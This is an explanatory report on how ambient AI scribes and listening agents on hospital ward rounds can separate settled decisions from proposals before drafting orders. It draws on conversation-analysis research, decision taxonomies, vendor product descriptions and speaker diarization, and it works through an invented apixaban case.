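# Telling discussion from orders when an AI listens to hospital ward rounds

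## What happens between a remark on a ward round and an order in the record?

A ward round is a hospital team's regular review of each of its patients, at the bedside or nearby. The team goes over how the patient has done since the last review, works out what that means and decides what to do next, nearly all of it aloud. Someone then has to write a note of what the team found and plans, and enter orders, which are instructions in the patient's record, such as to give or stop a drug, do a test or make a referral.

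Software now does some of this writing. An ambient scribe records clinical talk and drafts a note from it. A listening agent also prepares or takes actions in the record, such as drafting orders. Companies built the early products mostly for the clinic, where one clinician talks with one patient and has no colleague there to overrule them. On a round, several clinicians may argue for and against the same drug before anyone decides. Software that drafts orders from such talk has to separate what the team chose from what it considered.

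### Who takes part, and why the talk is so mixed

Priest, Bereknyei and colleagues (2010), in *Relationships of the Location and Content of Rounds*, give a minimal definition of rounds in American teaching hospitals. Junior members of the team present each patient to senior members, and the group then decides on the day's care, often with the patient and family. They timed 51 rounds at four hospitals in 2007 and 2008. Rounds in internal medicine (general adult medicine) averaged 105 minutes for about nine patients, or under twelve minutes each. Four doctors took part, with one or two medical students and two or three nurses or other staff. Children's rounds had eight doctors and about twelve other staff.

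The attending physician (in Britain, the consultant) is the senior doctor responsible for the patient and usually leads the round. Residents, who are doctors in training, present patients and often enter the orders. The nurse looking after the patient knows what happened overnight and will carry out much of the plan. A pharmacist checks drugs and doses, and physiotherapists and occupational therapists report on how the patient moves and copes. A consulting specialist is a doctor from another specialty, such as cardiology, who advises on the patient but isn't in charge of the case.

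Not all of these people are in earshot. The Royal College of Physicians' *Modern ward rounds*, a British guideline, treats input from the patient's own nurse as essential and a pharmacist's input as essential for most patients, but does not require either to attend throughout. On the British children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which draws on fieldwork in three settings, only doctors and medical students joined the round. The attending physician led, a trainee wrote up the notes and plans, and pharmacists had no part in routine decisions. A microphone on such a round would miss a pharmacist's objection, because the pharmacist would have to raise it later, elsewhere.

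The talk is mixed because the round serves several purposes at once. The Royal College of Physicians lists confirming the diagnosis, answering the patient's questions, reviewing progress, running safety checks, teaching, revising the plan, completing the documentation and assigning tasks. On the adult rounds that Priest and colleagues timed, discussion of patients took about 48 minutes, conversation with patients and families 25, and teaching 10, or 9% of the round. Other studies found a higher share of teaching. *Making clinical teaching visible*, a pilot study, found that about 25% of round time was addressed to students, and cites earlier studies that found 12% and 18%. The figures probably differ partly because each group counted different things as teaching.

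Teaching can sound exactly like a plan. An attending physician who tells a student "you'd give iron for this" may be explaining the usual treatment or planning it for the patient in the bed. Minute counts also don't show how closely the activities are mixed, because the observers on the American rounds gave each minute a single label. If the attending physician read out a result, quizzed a student about it and changed the plan within one minute, the observers recorded only one activity.

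Even without software, there is a gap between the talk and the order. The Royal College of Physicians advises teams to divide up roles so that somebody can order investigations during the round. *A systems analysis of ward rounds in plastic surgery* followed one British surgical ward for six days and found that the most junior doctor ordered every requested test after the round. Until then, that doctor had to keep track of the decisions for a whole ward, in memory or on paper. Vendors sell listening agents largely as a way to relieve doctors of this kind of work.

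### An invented example

In an invented example, a patient who has had a gastrointestinal bleed (bleeding in the gut) is waiting for an endoscopy, or "scope", in which a doctor passes a camera into the gut to look for the source. Before the bleed, the patient took apixaban, a blood thinner that protects against strokes and dangerous clots but also makes bleeding worse. The team stopped it on admission and is discussing this morning when to restart it.

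(1) The resident says, "We could restart apixaban today." (2) The cardiologist, a consulting specialist, agrees, "I'd restart it, five twice a day." (3) The pharmacist adds, "His creatinine is up, so check the dose." (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, and the kidneys clear part of each dose of apixaban.) (4) The attending physician answers, "Not before the scope. If the haemoglobin is stable tomorrow, restart then." (Haemoglobin is the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, and a falling level suggests he is still bleeding.) (5) The nurse asks, "So hold it today?" (6) The attending physician replies, "Hold today. Repeat the haemoglobin at six."

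A settled decision is a course of action that the team treats as agreed or that someone with the authority to decide has chosen. A conditional decision is a settled decision that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. A proposal is a suggested course of action that is not yet settled. The six remarks fit these categories as follows.

| Course of action | Status | Remarks | What the record needs |
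|---|---|---|---|
| Hold apixaban today | Settled decision | 4, 5, 6 | No new drug order, provided that the old one is no longer active |
| Repeat the haemoglobin at six | Settled decision | 6 | An order for a blood test |
| Restart apixaban tomorrow | Conditional decision | 4 | Nothing active yet, but something that brings the question back tomorrow |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, starting now | Proposal, turned down | 1, 2 | Nothing |

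The last row shows the likely false order, meaning a suggested, draft or signed order for something the team did not decide. This mistake is easy to make because the first two remarks include the drug, dose, frequency and start date that an order form requires. The decisions contain much less detail. Nobody says "apixaban" after the first remark, and the words that settle the matter, "Hold today", don't name a drug. A program that searches for drug names with doses will find the rejected proposal first.

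The decisions also leave some things open. The attending physician set two conditions for restarting, the endoscopy and a stable haemoglobin, but didn't say what to do if the haemoglobin is stable and the endoscopy is delayed by a day. The dose is unsettled because nobody answered the pharmacist's query. "Six" could mean this evening or tomorrow morning. The people at the bedside may well know which, but the order has to be entered with a specific time.

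### From sound to action

The University of Oklahoma's *Health and Tulsa Campuses*, a support page for staff who use a scribe made by the company Abridge, describes the process from the clinician's point of view. Clinicians record the whole encounter and explain their reasoning aloud as they go. An outside vendor turns the audio into a note and orders, which go back to the record system for the clinician to review and sign. The full process has nine steps when the vendor's part is broken down.

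1. A phone or a microphone in the room records the talk. This can fail before any AI comes into it. At one of their hospitals Priest and colleagues worked from audio, and they had to discard five of twelve rounds because the recordings were incomplete or too poor to score. The equipment dates from 2007 and 2008, but the hallways and the people talking over each other have not gone away.

2. Speech recognition converts the sound into words. A small slip can do a lot of damage here: if the software loses the "Not" at the start of the fourth remark, "before the scope" reads like permission.

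3. The software labels the speakers. Speaker diarization divides the recording by voice, so that each stretch belongs to speaker A, B and so on, and speaker identification links a voice to a named person or a professional role. With diarization alone, the transcript has B in favour of apixaban and D against it, and nothing to show that D is in charge.

4. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, goes through the transcript and extracts findings, plans and possible orders. Most of the burden of telling discussion from decision falls on this step. Scribes do filter what they hear: KFF Health News, in *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, describes them dropping small talk that has no bearing on the visit. The cardiologist's remark would survive any such filter, since it bears on the patient and is clinically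 sensible.

5. The software drafts the note. A careful system also keeps the provenance of each statement, meaning the turns of the transcript from which it came, so that a reader can check it.

6. The software lists a suggested order. This is text that describes a possible order, and it has no effect until a clinician acts on it.

7. Someone or something turns the suggestion into a draft order (clinicians also say "pended"), which sits in the record's ordering system without a signature. Suki, another scribe company, calls this "staging": its software recognises a prescription in the conversation and fills in the directions for use, the quantity and the refills.

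8. An authorised clinician approves the draft, which makes it a signed order.

9. Staff act on it. The pharmacy supplies the drug, the nurse gives it, or somebody draws the blood.

Not every product has every step, and some go straight from extraction to a draft order. In either case, a false order can first hurt the patient at the same point. A mistake made in the first seven steps is still only text. The signature turns it into an instruction, and it reaches the patient at step nine, when the nurse hands over the tablet. A pharmacist or nurse may catch it in between, but once the order is signed, the drug will be given unless somebody objects.

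Requiring a doctor to sign each drafted order doesn't catch two kinds of error. The first comes from the note. On the British children's wards, nurses organised their work from the documented medical plan as well as from what doctors and families told them. If a doctor skims and signs a note that mistakenly says "restart apixaban today", a colleague on the evening shift can write the order by hand in good faith, even though the listening agent never drafted it. The second is a missed order, where a decision was settled but the system drafted no order for it. If the software misses the haemoglobin test, the doctor has no draft to review or sign, and nobody comes to take blood at six o'clock. Missing a conditional decision does harm more slowly, by leaving the patient without protection against clots for extra days.

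### What the products do with orders in late 2026

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot suggests orders but does not place them. According to Microsoft's *Manage orders*, the software finds possible orders in the transcript, including drugs, immunisations, referrals, imaging and laboratory tests, and lists them as numbered rows of text, which Microsoft calls "memory aids". The clinician can edit the wording, copy it, or use it as a search term in the record system, but cannot add a row. If the hospital's technical staff switch on an integration, Dragon Copilot sends each suggestion to the record system, which matches it to one or more items the hospital can order and shows the clinician a list to choose from, but the clinician still places the order. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes the same arrangement for the version that runs inside Epic, the record system with the largest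 share of American acute-care hospitals.

Several competitors go as far as drafting the order. Abridge's *Product Pulse* describes draft orders that appear in the record right after the visit, matched to the health system's catalogue and preference lists. Oracle (2026), which also sells a record system, announced in February that its Clinical AI Agent drafts orders for tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up appointments from the conversation during an appointment. Epic released its own tool the same week, which it says "queues up orders based on the conversation". That could mean either suggested or draft orders.

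The timing of suggestions also differs. Ambience Healthcare's *The Only AI Platform Built for the Full Clinical Workflow* lists a feature called Medication Order Assist that suggests drug orders during the visit. This is convenient in a clinic, but on the invented round, a suggestion made after the second remark would put apixaban on the screen before the attending physician had spoken. Software that waits until the conversation ends would at least have the refusal in its transcript.

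It is harder to tell what triggers a suggestion, because the companies publish little about it. Microsoft writes that Dragon Copilot applies "strict criteria", which it does not list, and tells clinicians to "verbalize a clear intent to place an order". This makes sense for a lone clinician who will also sign the resulting order. It helps less on a round, where the cardiologist's "I'd restart it, five twice a day" expresses intent about as clearly as anyone does, but the cardiologist is not the one deciding. Abridge also says that its software listens for spoken intent. Yet when Abridge (2025) announced the first pilot of the function, it described the software bringing up medications "mentioned during patient encounters", and a family doctor praised it for having the drugs she had "talked through" ready in the record. Intent and mention are nearly equivalent in an office visit, but in the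 apixaban exchange they would lead to opposite orders.

Some tools also draw on information beyond the conversation when they suggest orders. Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, explained in *Epic Ambient AI Charting Released and More Updates on Epic's AI Solutions* (2026) that Epic's tool refers to what the patient has had before and to what is clinically indicated. Oracle fills in details from the patient's past orders, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences, and Ambience Healthcare combines the patient's history and the current discussion with best practice. This context should help complete many orders, since clinicians rarely dictate a full prescription, but it could also make a false order look more credible. If the invented patient took 5 mg twice a day at home, for example, the chart would match the cardiologist's rejected proposal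 and make it look better supported than the decision to wait.

None of the companies behind these order functions describes a team debating at the bedside. In June 2025 Abridge announced the launch of note-writing for hospital inpatients and an orders pilot with outpatient clinicians. By June 2026 it was live at more than 300 health systems and offered notes that prepare inpatient clinicians for rounds, along with orders "for clinician review" after the encounter, but it didn't specify whether those orders extend to rounds (Abridge, 2026). In March 2026 Oracle extended its agent to inpatient and emergency care, where it drafts notes. Ambience's inpatient products rely on the chart, partly because, by the company's account, about half of inpatient encounters involve no conversation to record (Pennic, *Ambience Healthcare Launches Chart-Aware Inpatient AI Suite*, 2026). Bedside nurses use Epic's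 tool at 11 health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* describes one hospital that uses it this way, where nurses narrate their assessments aloud and then check the draft. This is close to dictation, because the nurse is the only speaker and has no colleague contradicting her.

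The companies' descriptions of speaker labelling reflect the same origins. Ambience Healthcare promises to tell apart clinicians, patients, family members and interpreters, and Oracle claims high accuracy in recognising the voices of patients, caregivers and clinicians. Neither claims to tell an attending physician from a resident, a distinction the apixaban exchange depends on.

None of these six companies advertises a system that places orders from overheard talk without a signature. Oracle has physicians review and approve orders, Abridge sends its output to the record for review and signature, Suki asks for sign-off, and with Microsoft's Dragon Copilot the clinician places the order. Epic and Ambience describe orders that the software queues or suggests, which implies the same step without stating it. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and the final step also depends on local rules.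 Microsoft, for example, tells clinicians to follow their organisation's guidelines for placing the order. If one of these products did turn the cardiologist's remark into an order for apixaban, the order would wait for someone to sign or delete it, quite possibly the resident who suggested restarting the drug.

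## How does a clinical team settle a plan, and whose word settles it?

Much of what lets people recognise a decision lies outside the sentence that states it. Everyone at the invented bedside would leave knowing that the patient gets no apixaban today, even though two doctors had just spoken in favour of it. They would know from the attending physician's words and rank, and from the nurse's check at the end.

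### What counts as a decision

*What is a medical decision?* (Ofstad, Frich and colleagues, 2016) is based on videos of 380 encounters between patients and 59 physicians at a Norwegian teaching hospital, from 2007 and 2008. Only 58 were ward rounds; 291 came from outpatient clinics and 31 from the emergency room. Four physicians studied 30 encounters in internal medicine, debated when a remark became a decision, and sorted the decisions into categories. They then tried these on 20 more encounters, chosen for variety, and revised the categories twice. They named the result DICTUM, the Decision Identification and Classification Taxonomy for Use in Medicine.

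In DICTUM, a statement counts as a decision if it commits to a clinically relevant course of action, or if it concerns the patient's health and carries weight because a medical expert makes it. Telling a patient that he needs an operation or that he has mild asthma therefore counts. The statement must also be about the particular patient. "I think you got lung cancer due to smoking" is a decision, but the remark that smoking is the most common cause of lung cancer is general information. This requirement excludes much bedside teaching, but not ambiguous remarks such as "you'd give iron for this".

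The same group then applied the scheme to 372 of the videos. In *Clinical decisions presented to patients in hospital encounters*, Ofstad, Frich and colleagues counted 4,976 decisions, an average of 13.4 per encounter, with a range of 2 to 40. The encounters lasted 22 minutes on average.

| Category | Share of decisions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 30% | Diagnosis, cause, outlook or general state of health |
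| Evaluating a test result | 17% | Judging a finding good, bad or unclear |
| Drug-related | 13% | Starting, stopping, changing, continuing or withholding a drug |
| Gathering additional information | 10% | Ordering a test, asking a colleague, obtaining outside records |
| Contact-related | 10% | Admission, discharge, follow-up, referral |
| Advice and precaution | 8% | What the patient should do or watch for |
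| Therapeutic procedure | 5% | Surgery, wound care, radiation therapy |
| Deferment | 4% | Putting a decision off, or declining to make it |
| Legal and insurance | 2% | Sick leave, drug refunds, fitness to drive |
| Treatment goal | 1% | A target, such as a blood pressure |

Most of these decisions belong in the note and need no order. The categories that regularly lead to an order (drugs, information, contact and procedures) add up to 38%, or about five decisions per encounter. Even that overestimates the number of orders, since continuing a drug or asking a colleague needs no new order. The total also depends heavily on how a decision is defined. Earlier studies, which mostly left out judgements about diagnosis and test results, found averages of three to seven decisions per encounter.

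Physicians do not fully agree on what counts as a decision, even with a written codebook and videos they can replay. Four physicians who coded the same five videos reached 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, just below the usual threshold of 0.80 for reliable coding. One physician then coded all 372 videos, and a colleague who independently coded every twentieth agreed with him at 0.61 on a similar scale. Software that has to find decisions in live talk therefore has a slightly imprecise target.

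The people in the conversation don't always agree on whether a decision was made, either. After 315 outpatient cancer consultations, Leppin and colleagues asked the patients and physicians whether one had been made (*Was a decision made?*, cited in Ofstad (2015), *Medical decisions in 372 hospital encounters*, the doctoral thesis behind this work). About 58% of patients and 55% of physicians said yes, but patient and physician gave the same answer in only 68% of cases. If their answers had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 51% of the time.

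### Decisions made before anyone reaches the bedside

Ofstad also sorted decisions by when the doctor made them. A preformed decision exists before the encounter starts, and the doctor presents it as information. A here-and-now decision comes out of the conversation and examination. A conditional decision sets out what will happen if events take a certain course. Across all settings, 71% of decisions were here-and-now, 16% preformed and 13% conditional. On ward rounds, the preformed share was 39.3%, significantly higher than in the clinic or the emergency room.

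Teams often meet before they see patients. Norwegian hospitals have a formal pre-round meeting where doctors can look at results and discuss difficult problems with colleagues. Senior doctors attend it but, Ofstad writes, rarely do the round themselves, so the doctor at the bedside may be passing on a decision by somebody who isn't there. *Clinical Decision-Making During Psychiatric Ward Rounds*, an observational study of real rounds, also reports that every round began with the team discussing all its patients, after which each patient came in for a conversation that averaged under six and a half minutes.

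One of the ward-round examples in the DICTUM codebook is "We have increased your blood pressure medication". Somebody has probably entered that order already, so a listening agent that enters it again could raise the dose twice. The mistake is easy to make because a doctor says the sentence with full authority, and it names a drug group and a change. An agent that starts recording in the meeting room has the opposite problem, because it picks up the whole argument that the bedside version leaves out.

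DICTUM's conditional category is also broader than "conditional decision" as defined for the apixaban example. It includes "If we don't get good blood sugar control, we may need to introduce metformine", said to a patient with diabetes. The doctor is warning the patient that metformin may be needed, but nobody has decided to give it, even if the blood sugar stays high. "If the haemoglobin is stable tomorrow, restart then" does settle what to do once the condition is met.

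DICTUM was built around a doctor talking to a patient, which limits its use for a team. On the invented round, the cardiologist and the attending physician are both medical experts making statements about this patient's treatment. "I'd restart it, five twice a day" arguably meets the definition just as "Not before the scope" does, and the taxonomy has no rule for choosing between them.

### How a proposal becomes a decision

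Conversation analysts use detailed transcripts of recordings to study how people get things done through talk. Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, used this method to trace proposals through to their outcomes. The study drew on about ten hours of video from 15 meetings in which Finnish pastors and cantors (church musicians) chose hymns and planned services, a setting very different from a hospital. Stevanovic collected 297 sequences from these meetings, each beginning with a proposal.

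A proposal became a joint decision when the person receiving it showed that they understood what it was about (access), showed that they thought it a good idea (agreement), and committed to acting on it (commitment). Each step depends on the one before. In one sequence the pastor suggests a hymn, and the cantor finds the page, remarks that she had been looking at the same one, and then says "let's take it". Both write it down. If the conversation moves on before commitment, the result is a non-decision, in which the proposal lapses without anyone having rejected it.

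By this account, the resident and the cardiologist agree on restarting apixaban, but the plan is not settled. The resident proposes it, and the cardiologist evidently understands and approves. But "I'd restart it" describes what the cardiologist would do, and nobody commits to restarting the drug before the pharmacist brings up the patient's kidney function. The plan to hold the drug is fully settled, because the nurse puts it into her own words, "So hold it today?", and the attending physician confirms it to her, the person who would otherwise have given the tablet.

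Unlike a ward round, most of the church meetings had only two participants and no chairperson. The cantor had more say over music, but the two could negotiate even that. Stevanovic deliberately left roles out of the explanation in this study. An explanation of ward rounds that did the same would leave out most of what people use to tell whether a matter is closed.

### Why the same words can be a proposal or a decision

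Stevanovic (2023), in *Deontic authority*, defines deontic authority as a person's capacity to determine what others must, may or must not do. "Deontic" comes from a Greek word for what is binding. Stevanovic's *Participants' Deontic Rights and Action Formation* distinguishes this authority from epistemic authority, which is about knowing what is true. The pharmacist may know more than anyone else present about apixaban and kidneys without having the right to decide whether the patient gets the drug.

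In *Deontic Authority in Interaction*, Stevanovic and Peräkylä examined how people claim such rights, again in church workplace meetings. A speaker can assert a plan or propose one. Someone who says "We're restarting apixaban today" treats the matter as closed, whereas someone who asks "Could we restart apixaban today?" gives the listeners a part in deciding. In replying, listeners accept or resist the plan, and also the speaker's right to make it. Suppose a resident announces that the team is restarting apixaban and the attending physician answers, "Yes, I think that's reasonable." The attending physician has accepted the plan but treated the announcement as a request for approval.

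A speaker's wording shows what rights they are claiming, which may not be the rights they have. Stevanovic calls the claim a deontic stance and the actual right a deontic status. When the two differ, listeners rely on status. For example, a doctor tells a nurse, "I'll need a 19 gauge needle, IV tubing, and a preptic swab." Grammatically this is a statement about the doctor, but the nurse hears an instruction because the doctor is entitled to the nurse's help in that procedure. In Stevanovic's other example, a four-year-old tells her mother that she needs a spoon. The sentence works in the same way because the child has a claim to be fed, even though she has no general authority over her mother.

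On a round, "Let's restart apixaban today" is a suggestion if it comes from a medical student, who has no right to decide it. From a resident it is a proposal, unless the attending physician has left such choices to the resident. From the cardiologist it is usually advice, which differs from a proposal because the person receiving it keeps the final responsibility for deciding. From the attending physician it is probably a decision, but attending physicians also think aloud, and some put forward a wrong plan to see whether a trainee will object.

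Stevanovic also observes that people with a great deal of authority rarely need to command, while people with little often phrase things more forcefully. If that holds on ward rounds, a system that looks for firm language will be unreliable at detecting orders. A hesitant "I'd quite like another haemoglobin at six" from the attending physician will get blood drawn, while an emphatic "We have to restart this today" from the resident may lead to no action.

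People can also pass the right to decide to one another. Toerien (2026), in *It's your choice to make*, finds this in recorded British neurology consultations, building on earlier work in which clinician and patient each tried to hand the other the right to decide on a treatment. Those conversations were one-to-one, but the same thing could easily happen between colleagues. If the attending physician says, "Whatever cardiology wants," the cardiologist says, "It's really up to you," and both walk on, nobody has decided what to do about the apixaban.

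### Three rules for a team that disagrees

Evidence about what happens when team members disagree comes mainly from cancer care. *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review, covers meetings in which specialists discuss patients around a table. These meetings resemble ward rounds only in part. In one interview study of 179 team members, the physician in charge of the patient made the final decision in 69% of the cases where opinions were split. A smaller study found that the chairperson also played a role. Researchers who observed discussions of 106 cases at two centres found that when different sources of authority conflicted, knowledge of the patient and clinical experience prevailed.

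These findings point towards the rule most people would guess, that the attending physician decides, although the 69% suggests that something else happens in a sizeable minority of disputes, even in formal meetings. The rule makes sense because the attending physician is responsible for the whole patient, including the parts that no specialist is looking at. It also lets everyone on the team work out whose answer to wait for, and it settles disputes quickly when the round has twelve minutes per patient.

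The rule fails when the attending physician is wrong about something a colleague knows. Suppose an attending surgeon wants to stop both of a patient's antiplatelet drugs (which keep blood cells called platelets from clumping) before an operation. The cardiologist points out that the patient had a coronary stent, a small tube that holds a heart artery open, put in three weeks ago. Stopping both drugs so early can let a clot form in the stent and cause a heart attack. An AI that applied the rule mechanically would treat the surgeon's remark as the plan and the cardiologist's as discussion.

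Alternatively, the specialist could decide within the specialty. This fits Stevanovic's observation that nobody has authority in every domain. A professor may choose the exam questions but have no say in whether a student comes by bus. Some hospitals apply this idea in their ordering rules, for instance by requiring a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics or for chemotherapy. In the stent case, letting the specialist decide would give the safer answer.

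It does much worse when a question belongs to two specialties, as the apixaban question does. The cardiologist is thinking about strokes, and a gastroenterologist would be thinking about the bleeding. Both could be right about their own risk, but somebody still has to weigh one against the other. Consulting specialists also usually believe they are giving advice, so a rule that turned every "I'd restart it" into a decision would give them a power that many don't think they are using.

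The most cautious option is to treat nothing as settled until someone has resolved the conflict aloud. The stent objection would then block the surgeon's plan until the surgeon answered it. The team would also have to state the final plan clearly, which helps the nurse, anyone who reads the note later, and any software in the room. This takes time, which the team may not have in an emergency.

A less obvious weakness is that existing orders continue while a question is unsettled, so the patient may still receive the disputed treatment. If the invented team had never stopped apixaban on admission, and this morning's argument had ended without an answer, the order would still be active and the nurse would have every reason to give the morning dose. Teams also resolve many disagreements later by phone, out of the microphone's range.

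For the invented patient, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Apixaban today | Restart tomorrow | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physician decides | Hold | Yes, if the endoscopy is done and the haemoglobin is stable | Open |
| Specialist decides (taking cardiology as the specialty) | Restart now | Does not arise | 5 mg twice daily, despite the pharmacist's query |
| Nothing settled until resolved aloud | Hold, since it is already stopped | Open until someone deals with the cardiologist's view | Open until someone answers the pharmacist |

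The repeat haemoglobin is the same in every row because nobody disputes it. Only the specialist rule has the patient taking a blood thinner before the endoscopy, because it gives no weight to the word of the doctor responsible for him. The other two rules give the same plan for today but different plans for tomorrow. If the attending physician's word is enough, the resident can prepare to restart the blood thinner and needs only the dose. If the disagreement has to be resolved aloud, the restart is still in doubt, because the cardiologist never replied after being overruled.

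For this case, a combination of rules seems better than any single one. The attending physician decides the plan, except where the hospital has formally given the choice to someone else, and an unanswered safety concern keeps open the part of the plan it affects. Under these rules, the team holds apixaban today, orders the blood test, and can't restart it tomorrow until somebody has dealt with the creatinine. The same rules would also catch the stent case. But someone has to recognise which remarks are safety concerns, and that can be hard when a remark is as brief as "check the dose".

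### Nurses, pharmacists and the right to order

The pharmacist's remark is a fact with a request attached, not a rival to the attending physician's decision, and its force depends on whether the creatinine really is up. Similarly, if a nurse says that the patient vomited his morning tablets, or that the endoscopy has moved to Thursday, the plan may have to change whatever the speaker's rank. A system that ranked remarks purely by seniority would give the least weight to the people most likely to know such things.

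Nurses also make many decisions themselves. *Managing daily intensive care activities*, a Finnish observational study, recorded eight intensivists (doctors who specialise in intensive care) and twelve charge nurses (nurses who lead a shift) as they talked aloud through their work. In 92 hours the doctors made 444 ad hoc decisions and the nurses 463, close to ten an hour between them. These decisions were about managing the unit, so they don't show that nurses were choosing drugs. But they do suggest that after staff make a plan on the morning round, many more decisions will follow before evening.

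The right to enter an order is separate from the right to settle a plan, and both vary between countries and hospitals. An attending physician can typically do both. A resident can usually sign orders, including for things the attending physician decided, so a check of the speaker's ordering rights would let the resident's apixaban proposal through. A consulting specialist may be able to enter orders but by local custom be expected only to recommend. Medical students can at most prepare an order for someone else to sign.

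Nurses and pharmacists commonly act under standing protocols, which are instructions the hospital has approved in advance for defined situations. A protocol might let a nurse replace potassium when a blood test shows it is below a set level, or let a pharmacist adjust a drug's dose to the patient's kidney function. If such a protocol covers apixaban, "His creatinine is up, so check the dose" could be the start of a change that the pharmacist may make without asking a doctor. Otherwise, it is a question for the doctors. The system can't determine which applies from the transcript alone, so it would need the hospital's list of who may order what.

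None of the three rules mentions the patient, who can refuse apixaban whatever the doctors agree. Patients may get little chance to take part. In the psychiatric rounds, researchers rated how far staff involved patients in decisions, and the average score was 14 out of 48. Ofstad found that doctors nearly always presented decisions to patients as facts and seldom invited them to deliberate. So a patient's silence after hearing the plan is weak evidence that he has accepted it.

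### Is silence assent?

The same doubt applies to the staff. On average, 6.4 people, including the patient, were present for each conversation on the psychiatric rounds, and 3.2 of them took an active part. The other half, who said nothing of substance about the case, may have had their say in the meeting beforehand, or they may have been students, busy, or unconvinced.

In the church meetings, people making proposals did not treat silence as agreement. In one of Stevanovic's transcripts, the cantor suggests a different use for a hymn and looks at the pastor, who doesn't answer for more than a second. The cantor then starts to question her own idea, wondering whether that version is still in use. The pastor hasn't rejected the proposal, but it can't go further without at least a sign that she has understood it.

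Hierarchy makes silence on a round harder to interpret. To voice disagreement with the attending physician, a resident has to contradict the person who will assess their training, in front of colleagues and perhaps the patient. The attending physician's phrasing may also make it harder to object, since "I'll need a haemoglobin at six" leaves no natural opening for disagreement. Silence from juniors can therefore mean full agreement or serious worry, and nobody should record it as either.

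It seems more useful to ask who is silent. When the attending physician has announced a plan, the decision stands whether or not the others speak, so their silence adds little. When a resident has proposed something and the attending physician says nothing, the plan is still undecided, because the person with the right to decide hasn't done so. An exception is when a resident reads out a routine list (continue the antibiotic, repeat the potassium, physiotherapy) and the attending physician walks to the next bed. A team that does this every morning will take the walking away as approval, and will usually be right. An outsider with only the audio couldn't know about the custom.

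The cardiologist's silence at the end of the apixaban exchange is of a different type. The cardiologist gave advice and the attending physician didn't take it. Under the usual division of roles, the decision to hold apixaban stands without the cardiologist's consent. But "cardiology agrees with holding apixaban" would be wrong in the note, and a summary that presents the conversation as a consensus could easily include that sentence.

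### Should the chart record dissent?

The cardiologist's view is worth recording because the doctor who reviews the patient tomorrow will want to know that cardiology thought the stroke risk high enough to restart now, particularly if the endoscopy slips by another day. If circumstances change, the team can also reconsider a written objection even when the people who heard it are off duty. If the outcome is bad, the record will show that the team weighed the risk.

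The first argument against recording who favoured what is that a full account would make the plan hard to find in notes meant for people in a hurry. A tired colleague could also see "cardiology: restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and take it for the current instruction, which is the kind of error the account was meant to prevent. Clinicians may also worry about how a written disagreement looks to the patient or to a lawyer, and people who expect the chart to name them may speak less freely (discussed in a later section).

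Recording the reason and leaving out the debate can reconcile most of this. For example, the note could read, "Apixaban held until after endoscopy. Cardiology advised restarting today because of stroke risk. Dose to be checked against kidney function before restarting." This note begins with the decision, keeps the one disagreement that could matter tomorrow, and shows that the pharmacist's question is still open. It can omit the resident's suggestion because the cardiologist's advice covers it. It can also omit any disagreement that the team resolved by finding that somebody had misread a result.

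### How much of the plan do people write down?

Even when nobody disagrees, a clear spoken decision can go unrecorded. Collins, Bakken and colleagues (2010), in *Agreement between common goals discussed and documented in the ICU*, measured this in an intensive care unit at a large academic medical centre. They took the goals that staff stated aloud for two everyday tasks, weaning patients off the ventilator and weaning them off sedation, and looked for those goals in the electronic record.

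The attending physician's note contained 81% of the stated ventilator goals but only 49% of the sedation goals. The nurses' structured forms had no place for sedation goals. Collins and colleagues report good agreement between the people who did the coding (above 0.82, where 1 is perfect), so the gap is unlikely to come from careless counting. However, the study covered a single unit with one commercial record system, well over a decade ago. A goal missing from the attending physician's note may also have reached the bedside by word of mouth.

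The same doctors, on the same unit, recorded four-fifths of the stated ventilator goals but half of the sedation goals, so there is no single human rate for software to match. A listening agent that captured 70% of stated goals would do worse than these doctors on ventilator goals and better on sedation goals. Collins and colleagues started with what people said and checked whether it was in the record, so they measured only omissions. Finding the human equivalent of a false order would mean starting from the record and looking for goals that nobody had set.

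## How does the system work out who is speaking, and about which patient?

To apply a rule that gives the attending physician the final say, the software has to recognize which voice is the attending physician's. It also has to work out which patient the team is discussing, which changes each time the team moves on.

### Dividing the recording by voice

Speaker diarization begins by finding the speech. The software cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long, and a neural network (a program that has learned patterns from many examples) estimates whether anybody is talking in each slice. Speech that the network misses is usually lost, because the later steps work only on what it marked as speech.

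The software then turns each second or two of speech into a long list of numbers that represents the voice. Researchers train the network that does this on recordings of many people, so that two stretches from one person give similar lists whatever the words are. A common measure of the similarity between two lists, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, which suggests one speaker, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which suggests two.

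Next, the software groups the stretches by speaker. One common method starts by treating every stretch as a separate speaker, joins the two most similar, and repeats this until no remaining pair is similar enough. The developers have to choose the similarity threshold. If it is too low, the cardiologist and the attending physician may come out as one speaker. If it is too high, the attending physician may be split into two, one who said "Not before the scope" and another who said "Hold today". Short remarks are the hardest to place because they contain so little sound to compare.

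People also talk at the same time. A simple system gives each moment a single speaker label, so if the nurse's "So hold it today?" overlaps with the reply, one of the two speakers loses some words. Newer systems estimate separately whether each likely speaker is talking, so they can label two people at once. They do this in windows of several seconds and use the voice representations to match speakers from one window to the next.

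Software that waits until the recording ends can compare all the speech in it before deciding who said what. Live software has to decide sooner, which makes it harder to keep track of how many people there are. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) describes tests of live systems on 1,907 recordings, including a simple check that subtracts the true number of speakers from the number the system found. A negative result means the system merged people, and a positive one means it split one person into several. Errors can cancel out, since a system that merges two doctors and splits a third in two still gets the total right.

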